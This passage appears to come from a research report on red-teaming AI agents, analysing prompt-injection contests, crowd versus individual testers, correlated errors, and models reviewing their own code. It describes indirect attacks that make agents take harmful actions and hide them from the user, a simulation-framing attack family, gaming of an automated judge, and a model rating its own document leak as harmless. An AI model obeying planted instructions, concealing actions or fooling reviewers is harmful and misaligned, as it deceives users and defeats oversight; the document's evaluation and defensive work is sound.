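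The improvement may be partly because the attackers' goals in AgentDojo are openly malicious. A model can refuse to steal data because it recognises theft, without having learned to ignore instructions planted by outsiders. Kurakin and colleagues therefore gave their attackers harmless goals, such as logging someone's vital signs during a task about booking a tutor. When the strongest attacker pursued these goals and no other guards were in place, Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the planted instruction in 99 of 100 scenarios.

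## What many reviewers find that one does not

In the study of twelve defences, a crowd of human attackers did better than the best individual. But a crowd also spends far more hours attacking than one person, so this gap alone doesn't show that different people find different things. Two larger contests and older experiments on ordinary software provide more evidence.

### Two public contests

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which anyone can attack AI agents for prizes. Nearly 2,000 people took part in one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor and judging partner. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they made 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, and that more than 60,000 succeeded.

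Each of the 44 scenarios set out the agent's job, the rules it had to follow, and what participants had to make it do. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep each patient's records from other patients. In direct attacks, the participant wrote to the agent as its user, while indirect attacks were attempts at agent hijacking. The organisers hid the models' names and paid $171,800 in prizes.

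A second contest, in late 2025, allowed only indirect attacks and defined success more strictly. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then didn't reveal it in its final reply to the user. For example, an assistant checking for urgent email had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed the results with staff from CAISI, UK AISI and several AI developers.

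The table compares the two contests. The totals for the first are sums of the figures that Gray Swan (2025) published for each model.

| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 (4 of them in a pilot round) |
| Attempts | 1,797,957 | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.5% | 3.2% |
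| Lowest and highest rate for a model | 1.5% and 6.5% | 0.5% and 8.5% |

In the first contest, participants broke every model in every scenario. In the second, they broke every model at least once, but the models differed much more. Excluding the pilot round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13.

Participants in the second contest had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They could read the conversation the agent was about to continue, and they knew exactly which action they needed it to take. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models, so the rates describe the models and not the products that people use.

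### Why 12.7 per cent is not successes divided by attempts

Zou and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 12.7 per cent for the first contest, with 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks and 5.7 per cent for direct ones. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* repeats the 12.7 per cent figure as the share of attacks that succeeded. But 62,137 of the 1,797,957 attempts succeeded, which is 3.5 per cent. In a later talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) put the rate at one violation in every 25 chats, or 4 per cent.

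If 12.7 per cent of the attempts had worked, there would have been about 228,000 successes. Averaging the models' rates can't produce 12.7 per cent either, because no model's rate was above 6.5 per cent. The separate figures for direct and indirect attacks are also both higher than 3.5 per cent, so no weighted average of the two can give the rate for all attempts.

The 12.7 per cent must therefore have a different base. Zou and colleagues define the success rate as successes divided by user sessions but don't explain how they calculated the average. They may have averaged the success rates of the individual scenarios. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed on an easy scenario and 9 of 900 succeed on a hard one, the average of the two rates is 25.5 per cent, but only 5.9 per cent of all attempts succeed. A contest can easily produce this gap, because people move on from an easy scenario once they have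 beaten it and keep trying the hard ones.

Another possibility is that the first contest's success rate of 12.7 per cent counts only the attempts that participants submitted for judging. In the second contest, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit it only if it seemed to have worked. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions. The second figure is very close to the first contest's rate, though this could be a coincidence.

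The comparison between 27.1 and 5.7 per cent is still useful if both figures have the same base. It would mean that indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones, which is a concern for an office assistant that reads strangers' emails. Part of the difference may come from the scenarios, since direct and indirect attacks had different targets.

None of these rates measures the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets through. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attack per scenario broke 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, and 10 to 100 attacks per scenario broke nearly all of them for most models.

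Some of the recorded successes were also false. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent speak French, which its rules forbade. One person got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the automated judge counted this as a success. Zou and colleagues describe several such cases but don't estimate how common they were. Anyone who pays a crowd for findings has to check them, because participants will look for weaknesses in the judging as well as in the agent.

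### How much the best participants contributed

In the second contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with two or three for each of the other 414. If the same people lead both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but made many more attempts. They may still have been more skilled if they chose harder targets, but Dziemian and colleagues don't report whether they did.

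Gray Swan lists five people who tied for first place in the first contest with exactly 924 "unique breaks" each. Since 924 is 21 × 44, each of them had probably broken all 44 scenarios on 21 of the 22 models and could not score any more there. A company that hired any one of these five would have learned that every scenario was breakable, but much less about how many different ways there were to break them.

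The variety of attacks in the second contest is its best evidence for using a crowd. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five groups. The largest contained 63 attacks, which all presented the conversation as a simulation. One person wrote all 63, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also came from one person each, and nine people contributed to the last.

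If a company had picked 10 of the 464 participants at random, it would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including the person behind the largest group. With 100 participants, the chance would have been about 22 per cent. A company that chose its testers by their past results would probably do better. Someone else might also have had the same idea as that person later.

The number of reviewers matters more when the model is hard to break. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, of which 0.5 per cent succeeded. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, so each person probably made about 83 attempts on average. Someone who makes 83 attempts with a 0.5 per cent chance each time has a 66 per cent chance of finding nothing. A company that hired one average participant would therefore probably have learned of no successful attacks, even though the whole group broke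 the model in 13 scenarios.

A large crowd can also fail. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules against obeying instructions in emails. If attempts had succeeded at the same rate as attacks on Opus 4.5 in the contest, about 30 would have worked.

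This result is less surprising given that the challenge had only one goal, and that nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the contest's 37 scenarios. Irarrázaval's attackers made only about three attempts each, while participants in the second contest averaged 585. Six thousand failures are good evidence that a casual attempt at this goal rarely works, with a success rate probably below 0.05 per cent. They are weaker evidence of what one determined person could do with 6,000 attempts.

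Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model in the second contest grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of the diminishing returns usually expected. But the count includes attacks that differ by only a few words. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant with one good idea could reword it and score again. A builder who wants to know what remains to be fixed would need a count of distinct weaknesses, which the paper doesn't give.

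Gray Swan has since made the second contest a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, which also tests the software around the model. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announces a $300,000 challenge in October 2026 meant to attract new red-teamers from all backgrounds. Recruiting newcomers makes sense because so few people wrote the most widely useful attacks in the second contest.

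### What carries over from one model to another

The contests also show how far the findings on one model apply to others. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran each once on the other models in the contest. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the other model. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 25 to 64 per cent of the time on other weak models and never on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in the first contest.

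Dziemian and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that some attacks are stronger than others, and one strong enough to beat the most resistant model will usually beat the rest, even if the models share no deeper weakness. If so, attacks that beat Opus 4.5 should have beaten the weaker models nearly every time, and they didn't. But many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

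A reviewer learns little by testing a strong model with attacks that worked on weak ones. The researchers published 95 attacks that beat Qwen but failed on every closed model they tested. Because they failed, the attacks are safe to publish, but they are also a poor test of a closed model. NIST recommends contests partly because the strongest models already resist the known attacks in fixed tests, so evaluators need people to invent new ones.

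Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. If the office assistant and the model that checks its actions come from the same developer, an email that fools the assistant may be more likely than average to fool the checker.

### Earlier experiments with many reviewers

Software engineers asked what an extra reviewer adds long before anyone built AI agents. In *N-Fold Inspection* (1990), Martin and Tsai proposed having several teams inspect the same requirements document, which describes what a program must do. Finding a fault there keeps programmers from building it into the program. The teams follow the same procedure without seeing each other's results, and a coordinator then merges their lists of faults. Martin and Tsai reported that the merged list contained far more faults than any one team's list.

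It is important that the teams work separately. If they met first, the later speakers would probably look for problems in the same places as the earlier ones, and the overlap between their lists couldn't be used to judge what each team could find alone. As with any added reviewer, though, part of the gain may come from the extra hours of review.

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired freelance developers to individually review the code of the same small web application, which had a known set of vulnerabilities. None of the reviewers found them all, and those with more experience did not reliably do better. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

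The result about experience is discouraging for a company choosing a reviewer, because experience is one of the few things it can check in advance. It is also a reason to hire several reviewers. If a company can't tell who will do well, hiring more than one protects it against having picked a poor one, even if they all tend to notice the same faults. The drawback is that the company will have more false reports to sort through.

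Bug bounties, in which a company offers to pay outsiders for each valid vulnerability they find, provide data from real products. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The title comes from Eric Raymond's claim that with enough people looking, every bug becomes easy for someone.

Maillart and colleagues found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a programme. In their model, the chance of finding another bug shrinks by a constant factor β with each one found. If β is 0.75, a researcher who has found one bug can expect to find three more on average, since β / (1 − β) = 3. They think this supports an earlier theory that each person has a particular mix of skills and habits, and so tries things that others would not, but finds little more after trying what occurs to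 them.

That would be a good reason to replace reviewers instead of extending their contracts. But the data can't show why a researcher stopped. Someone who ran out of ideas looks the same in them as someone who left for a better-paid programme, and the study found that researchers often moved to newly launched programmes, where bugs were easier to find.

The weekly number of bugs found also fell over time, roughly as 1/*t*^0.4 across the 35 programmes, where *t* is the time since launch. By the tenth week, a typical programme was finding bugs at about 40 per cent of its first-week rate. If that trend continues, doubling the length of a programme increases the total number of bugs found by about 52 per cent. Individual programmes varied a lot, and Twitter's rate hardly fell.

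They also report that the number of bugs found in a programme rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers who joined, which seems to suggest the opposite. This needn't mean that the hundredth researcher finds more than the first. A programme with many bugs or generous rewards will attract more people, and a product that keeps changing will keep acquiring new bugs.

### Independent programmers, shared errors

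Adding reviewers helps most when they miss different things. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested a similar assumption about programmers, that programs they write separately fail independently. Designers of safety-critical systems had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority's answer. That answer would be wrong only if several versions failed on the same input, which should almost never happen if failures are independent.

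Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write programs separately from one specification, then ran all the programs on a very large number of test inputs. They measured how often each program failed, used those rates to calculate how many inputs would make two or more programs fail if the failures were independent, and compared this with the actual number.

Suppose three versions each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 0.001², so we would expect about three such inputs in a million tests. Five would be little evidence against independence, but several hundred would rule it out.

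In the real experiment, the individual programs were very reliable, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, for instance because they involved an unusual case that was easy to overlook or get wrong, so programs failed on the same inputs even though the programmers hadn't copied from each other.

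Hard inputs can produce shared failures even when the programmers work entirely separately. In the example, suppose 1 per cent of the inputs are hard, each version fails on a tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version still fails on 1 input in 1,000. But the chance that at least two of the three fail on a hard input is 2.8 per cent, so a million tests will include about 280 shared failures instead of 3.

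Let *m* be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. The chance that two separately written versions both fail on a random input is the average of *m*², which equals the variance of *m* plus the square of its average. The two versions fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means every input is equally hard. The same formula applies to reviewers if *m* is the chance of missing a particular fault.

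Extra versions still help. In the example, a single version fails on 1,000 inputs in a million, while three together lose their correct majority on 280. That improvement is far smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. The experiment used students and a single programming task, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. It also studied people writing programs, whereas reviewers only have to notice someone else's mistakes. But a reviewer can probably overlook the same cases that several programmers overlook, and whether reviewers share oversights is also a question when language models review each other's work.

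### How many reviewers are enough?

If *pᵢ* is the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer finds fault *i*, then *n* reviewers working separately will find, on average,

Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

faults, summed over every fault in the system. Each new reviewer adds less than the one before, because the earlier reviewers have already found most of the easy faults. A fault with a *pᵢ* of zero remains however many people look.

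Suppose the office assistant contains 20 faults. Any one reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of finding each of the eight easy faults, a 15 per cent chance of finding each of another eight, and a 1 per cent chance of finding each of the last four. One reviewer will find about six faults on average. The table shows how many a larger group would find, both in this case and if all 20 faults were equally hard to find but one reviewer still found six on average.

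| Reviewers | Faults found, unequal difficulty | Faults found, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 16.4 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 18.5 | 20.0 |

The second reviewer adds three faults, while the last 80 reviewers together add about two. Ten reviewers would miss about five faults, though someone who assumed that every fault was equally hard to find would expect them to find nearly everything. These probabilities are invented, but the shape of the curve fits the older experiments fairly well.

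For the four hardest faults, changing the *pᵢ* would be better than adding reviewers of the same kind. If one of them is a flaw in the assistant's container, a hundred specialists in hostile emails may all miss it, while someone who tests containers for a living might find it on the first day. Giving the reviewers the source code could have a similar effect. CAISI's mixed team and UK AISI's deep access may have helped in this way.

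A company can estimate how many faults its system has from the overlap between two separate reviews. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and seeing how many in the next catch have marks. For the earlier pair of reviewers, who found 10 and 8 faults with 4 in common, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. This method assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. If they tended to miss the same faults and had 7 in common, the estimate would fall to about 11, the number the pair found between them, and the company would conclude that almost nothing was left even if the system really had 20.

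## Models reviewing their own work and each other's

Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, but their programs still failed on the same inputs. The same problem could arise with language models, since many developers now have a model write code and then ask that model or another to review it. Researchers can also run experiments on models that they can't run on people, such as removing a model's record of having written something, then showing it the same work again to see whether its verdict changes.

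### Judging work in the conversation that produced it

Suppose the office assistant has drafted an email that would send a file to an outside address. The builder's code could ask the assistant how risky the email is in the same conversation, or it could copy the email into a new session and ask the same model there. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

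In the neutral version of the tests, the work appeared in the user's first message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" version, it appeared as something the model had written earlier in the conversation. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

One test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. The models wrote fixes and rated how correct they were. In the neutral version, where the work looked like someone else's, the models rated a randomly chosen working fix higher than a randomly chosen failing one 99 per cent of the time. In the previous-turn and same-turn versions, where the work looked like their own, this fell to 92 and 89 per cent respectively. Ratings of failing fixes rose more than ratings of working ones, so a builder could not fully compensate by requiring a higher score.

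In another test, closer to agent security, Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write something insecure in code comments that looked like maintainers' notes. They kept only the fixes that followed these instructions, then asked the model whether to approve each one. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a fix when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral version, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Large differences in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

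Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings. In a new conversation, ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody. More reasoning before the rating didn't consistently help.

The effect was strongest when a model rated work it had just produced. In the SWE-bench test, models were mostly not as generous to another model's code placed in the same position, and working fixes still outranked failing ones 99 per cent of the time. This suggests that the format alone was not responsible. Khullar and colleagues think the model recognises its own answer in some way, and they compare the effect to people defending a course of action because they chose it. They also suggest that training models to behave consistently may contribute, but they don't settle on a cause.

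The bias doesn't appear in every task. Some models underrated the risk of computer actions they hadn't produced when the conversation presented the actions as theirs. But seven of the ten models judged essays by others more harshly, on average, when the essays were presented as their own. The tests were short, so it's unclear how strong the effect would be in an agent that has been working for hours.

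Builders could easily overlook this bias because they often test a reviewing model on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. On such a set, the same-turn format would look as good as the neutral one. A new session avoids most of the problem, but it uses more compute because the model has to process the material again.

CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent couldn't show whether builders judge their own work leniently, because the outside testers also differed in skills and incentives. This experiment used the same model, with the same ability, and changed only the presentation. It is good evidence that leniency towards one's own work can hide faults, at least in models. But it supports reviewing the work in a fresh session, which the same model can do.

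### What a fresh session leaves unchanged

Song found a much smaller benefit from removing the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean (ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song had models review the items under ten arrangements, with 90 sessions per arrangement.

Song's main score is F1, which combines recall (the share of planted errors that a review finds) with precision (the share of its reports that match a planted error). Claude scored 28.6 per cent in a fresh session and 27.1 per cent in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. When asked to review the work a second time in the same conversation, it scored 21.7 per cent, significantly worse than in a fresh session. Repeating a review in the same conversation therefore doesn't seem to be a good use of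 a second call.

The difference may be small partly because Claude had planted the errors deliberately, in separate sessions, rather than making them without noticing. Reviewing planted errors can't show much about whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested how models review code containing real mistakes. The two Amazon researchers had ten models change 140 open-source Python projects, then graded the results with hidden tests that the projects' developers had written. They collected 109 faulty implementations from each model and paired each one with the same model's correct implementation of the same request. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations in fresh sessions. The reviewers weren't told which model had written the code, and the researchers had removed identifying details from the project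 history.

| Reviewer | Own faulty code accepted | Other models' faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 68% to 82% | 37% to 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four models showed no clear difference, and the gap for Claude Opus 5 was barely distinguishable from zero. The largest gaps appeared even though the reviewers had neither the original conversation nor a label naming the author, so a fresh session doesn't always remove a model's preference for its own code.

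The GPT models were also more lenient with their own correct code, rejecting 14 to 34 per cent of it, compared with 45 to 61 per cent of other models' correct code. Failing to notice particular faults is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model may recognise its own style, but a simpler explanation is that requests are often ambiguous, and a second session of the same model tends to interpret them as the first did. Code that follows that interpretation looks right to the reviewer, whether or not it passes the hidden tests.

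Cuadron and Gupta probably strengthened this effect by using only code that its author had submitted as finished, usually after running its own tests. A reviewer that makes the same checks as the author will approve the code again, while a different model may make other checks and object, rightly or wrongly. This fits the idea that builders share the assumptions behind their code, and that a fresh session of the same model shares them too.

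### How far two models' findings overlap

If a fresh session shares the builder's assumptions, a different model might find other faults. Song tested this by comparing pairs of reviews. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, or 42.7 per cent. One fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7 per cent. The gain of 14 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 22, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

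In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 24 in common (56 × 64 / 150), found about 96 together and missed about 54. Each model found errors that the other missed, but they missed more of the same errors than expected under independence.

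To allow for items that were harder for every reviewer, Song also calculated the expected total separately within each item. The real total was still lower, but errors within an item can also differ in difficulty. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total by only two errors, to 87.

The type of material mattered as well. The table shows F1 scores for three of the arrangements.

| Material | Claude, fresh session | GPT-5.4, given the original request | GPT-5.4, without the request |
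|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 15.4% | 25.8% |

Claude scored higher on code because it made fewer reports that matched no planted error. When GPT-5.4 had the original request, it found 40.0 per cent of the errors in code and Claude found 36.7 per cent. But only 35.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's reports matched a planted error, compared with 46.9 per cent of Claude's. A company that can check every report might therefore prefer GPT-5.4 even for code. Song didn't test whether the differences between types of material could be due to chance, and each type had only ten items.

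A different model also makes its own mistakes. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 unmatched reports from outside models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these wrongly claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. Song counted only reports of planted faults as correct, so other unmatched reports may have described real faults that Claude had left in by accident.

The study has serious weaknesses, many of which Song points out:

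- Song worked alone, and the Claude reviews date from earlier experiments for which no raw model output survives. In one run, 92 per cent of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, so Song excluded it.
- A program matched reports to planted errors, and Song didn't check its matches by hand. It could credit a report that gave the right line number but described a different problem.
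- The program compared words with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. It may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings and made the mixed pair look better than it was.
- Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best of them. Across all combinations, though, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 per cent of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0 and 42.7 per cent.

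Song also repeated the comparison on an older public dataset with models from early 2024. The mixed pair did only 0.5 percentage points better than two same-model reviews, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Larger studies of other tasks confirm that models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They covered more than 350 models, and on one leaderboard the figure was about 60 per cent, according to Song's summary. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so a figure above a third doesn't necessarily mean the models learned the same falsehood.

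Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they came from the same developer or shared an underlying architecture, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from another company. They also found that accurate models agreed more with each other. Pairing the two strongest models available may therefore produce more shared errors than pairing two weaker ones, although each strong model makes fewer errors overall.

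How often two models make the same mistake can depend heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) covers four pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions that Anthropic's staff also used. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5 per cent of the time for one pair and 2.1 per cent for another. A low figure can mean that the models make different mistakes, or that one of them rarely makes any.

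Estimates of shared error are even higher for forecasting, though the evidence is less convincing. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for pairs of human forecasters. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so part of the 0.77 comes from the events rather than the models' training. Forecasting also differs from checking a program, because a fault in the program already exists and can be found, while the future may not be predictable at all.

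### A different reviewer or a better one?

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer than Claude Opus 4.6, not because it was a different model. Song checked this by comparing the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 items where all the sessions had worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points worse to 10 better, so the mixed pair may be no better than two GPT-5.4 reviews.

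Two Claude reviews found about 43 per cent of the errors, two GPT-5.4 reviews about 52 per cent, and the mixed pair about 57 per cent. Roughly 10 points of the mixed pair's 14-point lead over two Claude reviews therefore came from using GPT-5.4 at all, and 4 from combining it with Claude. These figures are approximate because the comparisons cover slightly different items. Song's weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so using a different model was not enough to improve the review.

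*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) swapped the writer and reviewer models to test whether the order matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each drafted solutions to 116 medium and hard programming contest problems, all published after the models' training data ended. A reviewing model then read the problem and the draft, without being able to run any code, and returned either the draft unchanged or a revised program. Hidden tests determined whether the final program was correct.

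| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude's reviews raised GPT-5.5's success rate by 18.1 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's reviews lowered Claude's by 8.6. If different blind spots were the main reason for the improvement, GPT-5.5's reviews should have helped Claude too. GPT-5.5 also gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts, more than two-thirds of what it gained from Claude's reviews. Xiang and colleagues think the stronger model has more to add to the weaker one's work than the reverse. They also suggest that Claude checked its drafts more thoroughly before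 submitting them, since it took 86 seconds per problem and GPT-5.5 took 39.

The reviewer in this experiment could discard the draft and solve the problem itself, so the results don't cleanly measure how well a model finds faults. If Claude had ignored every draft from GPT-5.5, it would have solved about 91 per cent of the problems, slightly more than it did as a reviewer. Using Claude alone also cost about half as much. GPT-5.5 would have scored 91.4 per cent if it had left all of Claude's drafts unchanged, and about 72 per cent if it had always started again. Its actual score was about halfway between the two.

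Xiang and colleagues inspected some of the changes by hand. In one harmful case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding a median with one that failed the hidden tests. One successful repair only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading the solution, which has little to do with finding faults. The researchers don't say how many repairs were like this. They recommend asking reviewers to decide first whether a draft needs changing.

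The difference between the two mixed orders could have been chance. With Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's programs, the pair solved 13 problems that the reverse order failed, and failed 5 that the reverse order solved. There is stronger evidence that each reviewer changed its writer's results, but it comes from one pair of models on short, self-contained programs.

### Running the code

Song asked the models to find faults by reading, and Xiang and colleagues forbade them to run anything. But in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, reviewers could write and run tests, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of computing time per review. They were right about whether an implementation was correct 53 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time, because half of the implementations were correct.

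| Reviewer | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten models and was right about 58 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra accepted faulty and correct code at almost the same rate. Suppose 20 of 100 changes to a program are faulty. At these rates, Astra would reject about 12 of the faulty changes and 47 of the correct ones, so a change it rejected would be no more likely to be faulty than one picked at random. Opus 5.5 would reject about 5 faulty changes and 6 correct ones. Its rejections would be worth investigating, but it would accept the other 15 faulty changes.

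The reviewers' tests ran and exercised the code in 94 to 98 per cent of reviews, and counting only those reviews hardly changed the results. But the faulty implementation failed the tests while its correct partner passed in only 2 to 13 per cent of pairs, depending on the model.

This is probably because a reviewer who misunderstands a request will write tests with the same misunderstanding. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the written requests alone. The developers' own correct code passed only 30 to 56 per cent of these test sets. Running code gives a reviewer new evidence about what it does, but the reviewer still needs to know what it should do.

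The written requests may account for some of these failures. Models wrote them from the hidden tests, and a reviewer would find it very hard to guess a behaviour that a test requires but the request omits. Three models checked each request for such gaps, but no person has reviewed the requests. In early trials, two models failed to solve about one in five of the requests in 16 attempts, though many of those may just be hard. The 53 per cent therefore depends partly on how well the requests describe what the tests require.

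Cuadron and Gupta also tested the effect of giving agents an outside verdict on their work. They gave each agent chains of 20 requests, with each request handled in a new session and building on the code from the previous one. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. Left alone, the ten agents completed 51 per cent of chains on average. In another run, whenever a request left tests failing, the agent was told that verification had failed, but not what the fault was, and had one chance to make a repair before the next request. Completion rose to 59 per cent.

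The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and for three of the ten models it could have been due to chance. The extra repairs also led agents to break a passing test in more of the chains (an increase of 3 to 9 points), perhaps because the repairing session had to work out what the code did before changing it.

More specific messages led to more repairs. In a version where the agent kept its original conversation, GPT-5.6 repaired 30 per cent of its failures after the bare message and 46 per cent when the message also named the failing tests. It took about three rounds of the bare message to reach the same repair rate. Naming the tests corrects the agent's idea of what it was supposed to build, while repeating a general complaint doesn't.

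The message came from the hidden tests, so it was always right about whether those tests had failed, and few real reviewers could be that accurate. To find out how much accuracy matters, Cuadron and Gupta added false alarms to 100 chains, counting a chain as complete only if every request passed before the agent moved on. GPT-6 Astra completed 49 chains without a reviewer and 64 with a reviewer that raised no false alarms. It still completed 64 when one in ten correct submissions drew a false alarm, but only 53 when half did.

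That simulation still caught every real failure. As a reviewer, GPT-6 Astra would let through 40 per cent of them and reject more than half of the correct code. If the messages came from it instead of from the hidden tests, most of the benefit would probably disappear. Cuadron and Gupta didn't test this, but their review results give strong reason to doubt that a reviewing model would produce the same gain.

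Different blind spots are the least supported of the three explanations. Song's mixed pair may have done no better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and in Xiang's experiment a different model made Claude's programs worse. Greater capability explains more of both results, but even the strongest reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study either accepted most of the faulty code or rejected much of the correct code. The hidden tests, which came from developers who knew what each change should do, helped because they contained information that neither the agent nor a reviewing model had.

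This favours separate reviewers who bring their own evidence of what the system should do, such as a customer's requirements or a test that the builder hasn't seen. A reviewer working from the same description as the builder adds less. There is still a modest case for using a different model as the reviewer when the cost is low, because it can reject code that the builder's model would approve. Some of those rejections will be wrong, so someone has to check them.

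### When someone is trying to fool the reviewer

None of these experiments measures attacks on an agent's guards. The closest is Khullar and colleagues' test with planted comments, where a model judged code it had written on a stranger's instructions. But the comments were meant to influence the model as it wrote the code. An attacker who knew that a second session would review the code could also add text meant to fool the reviewer.

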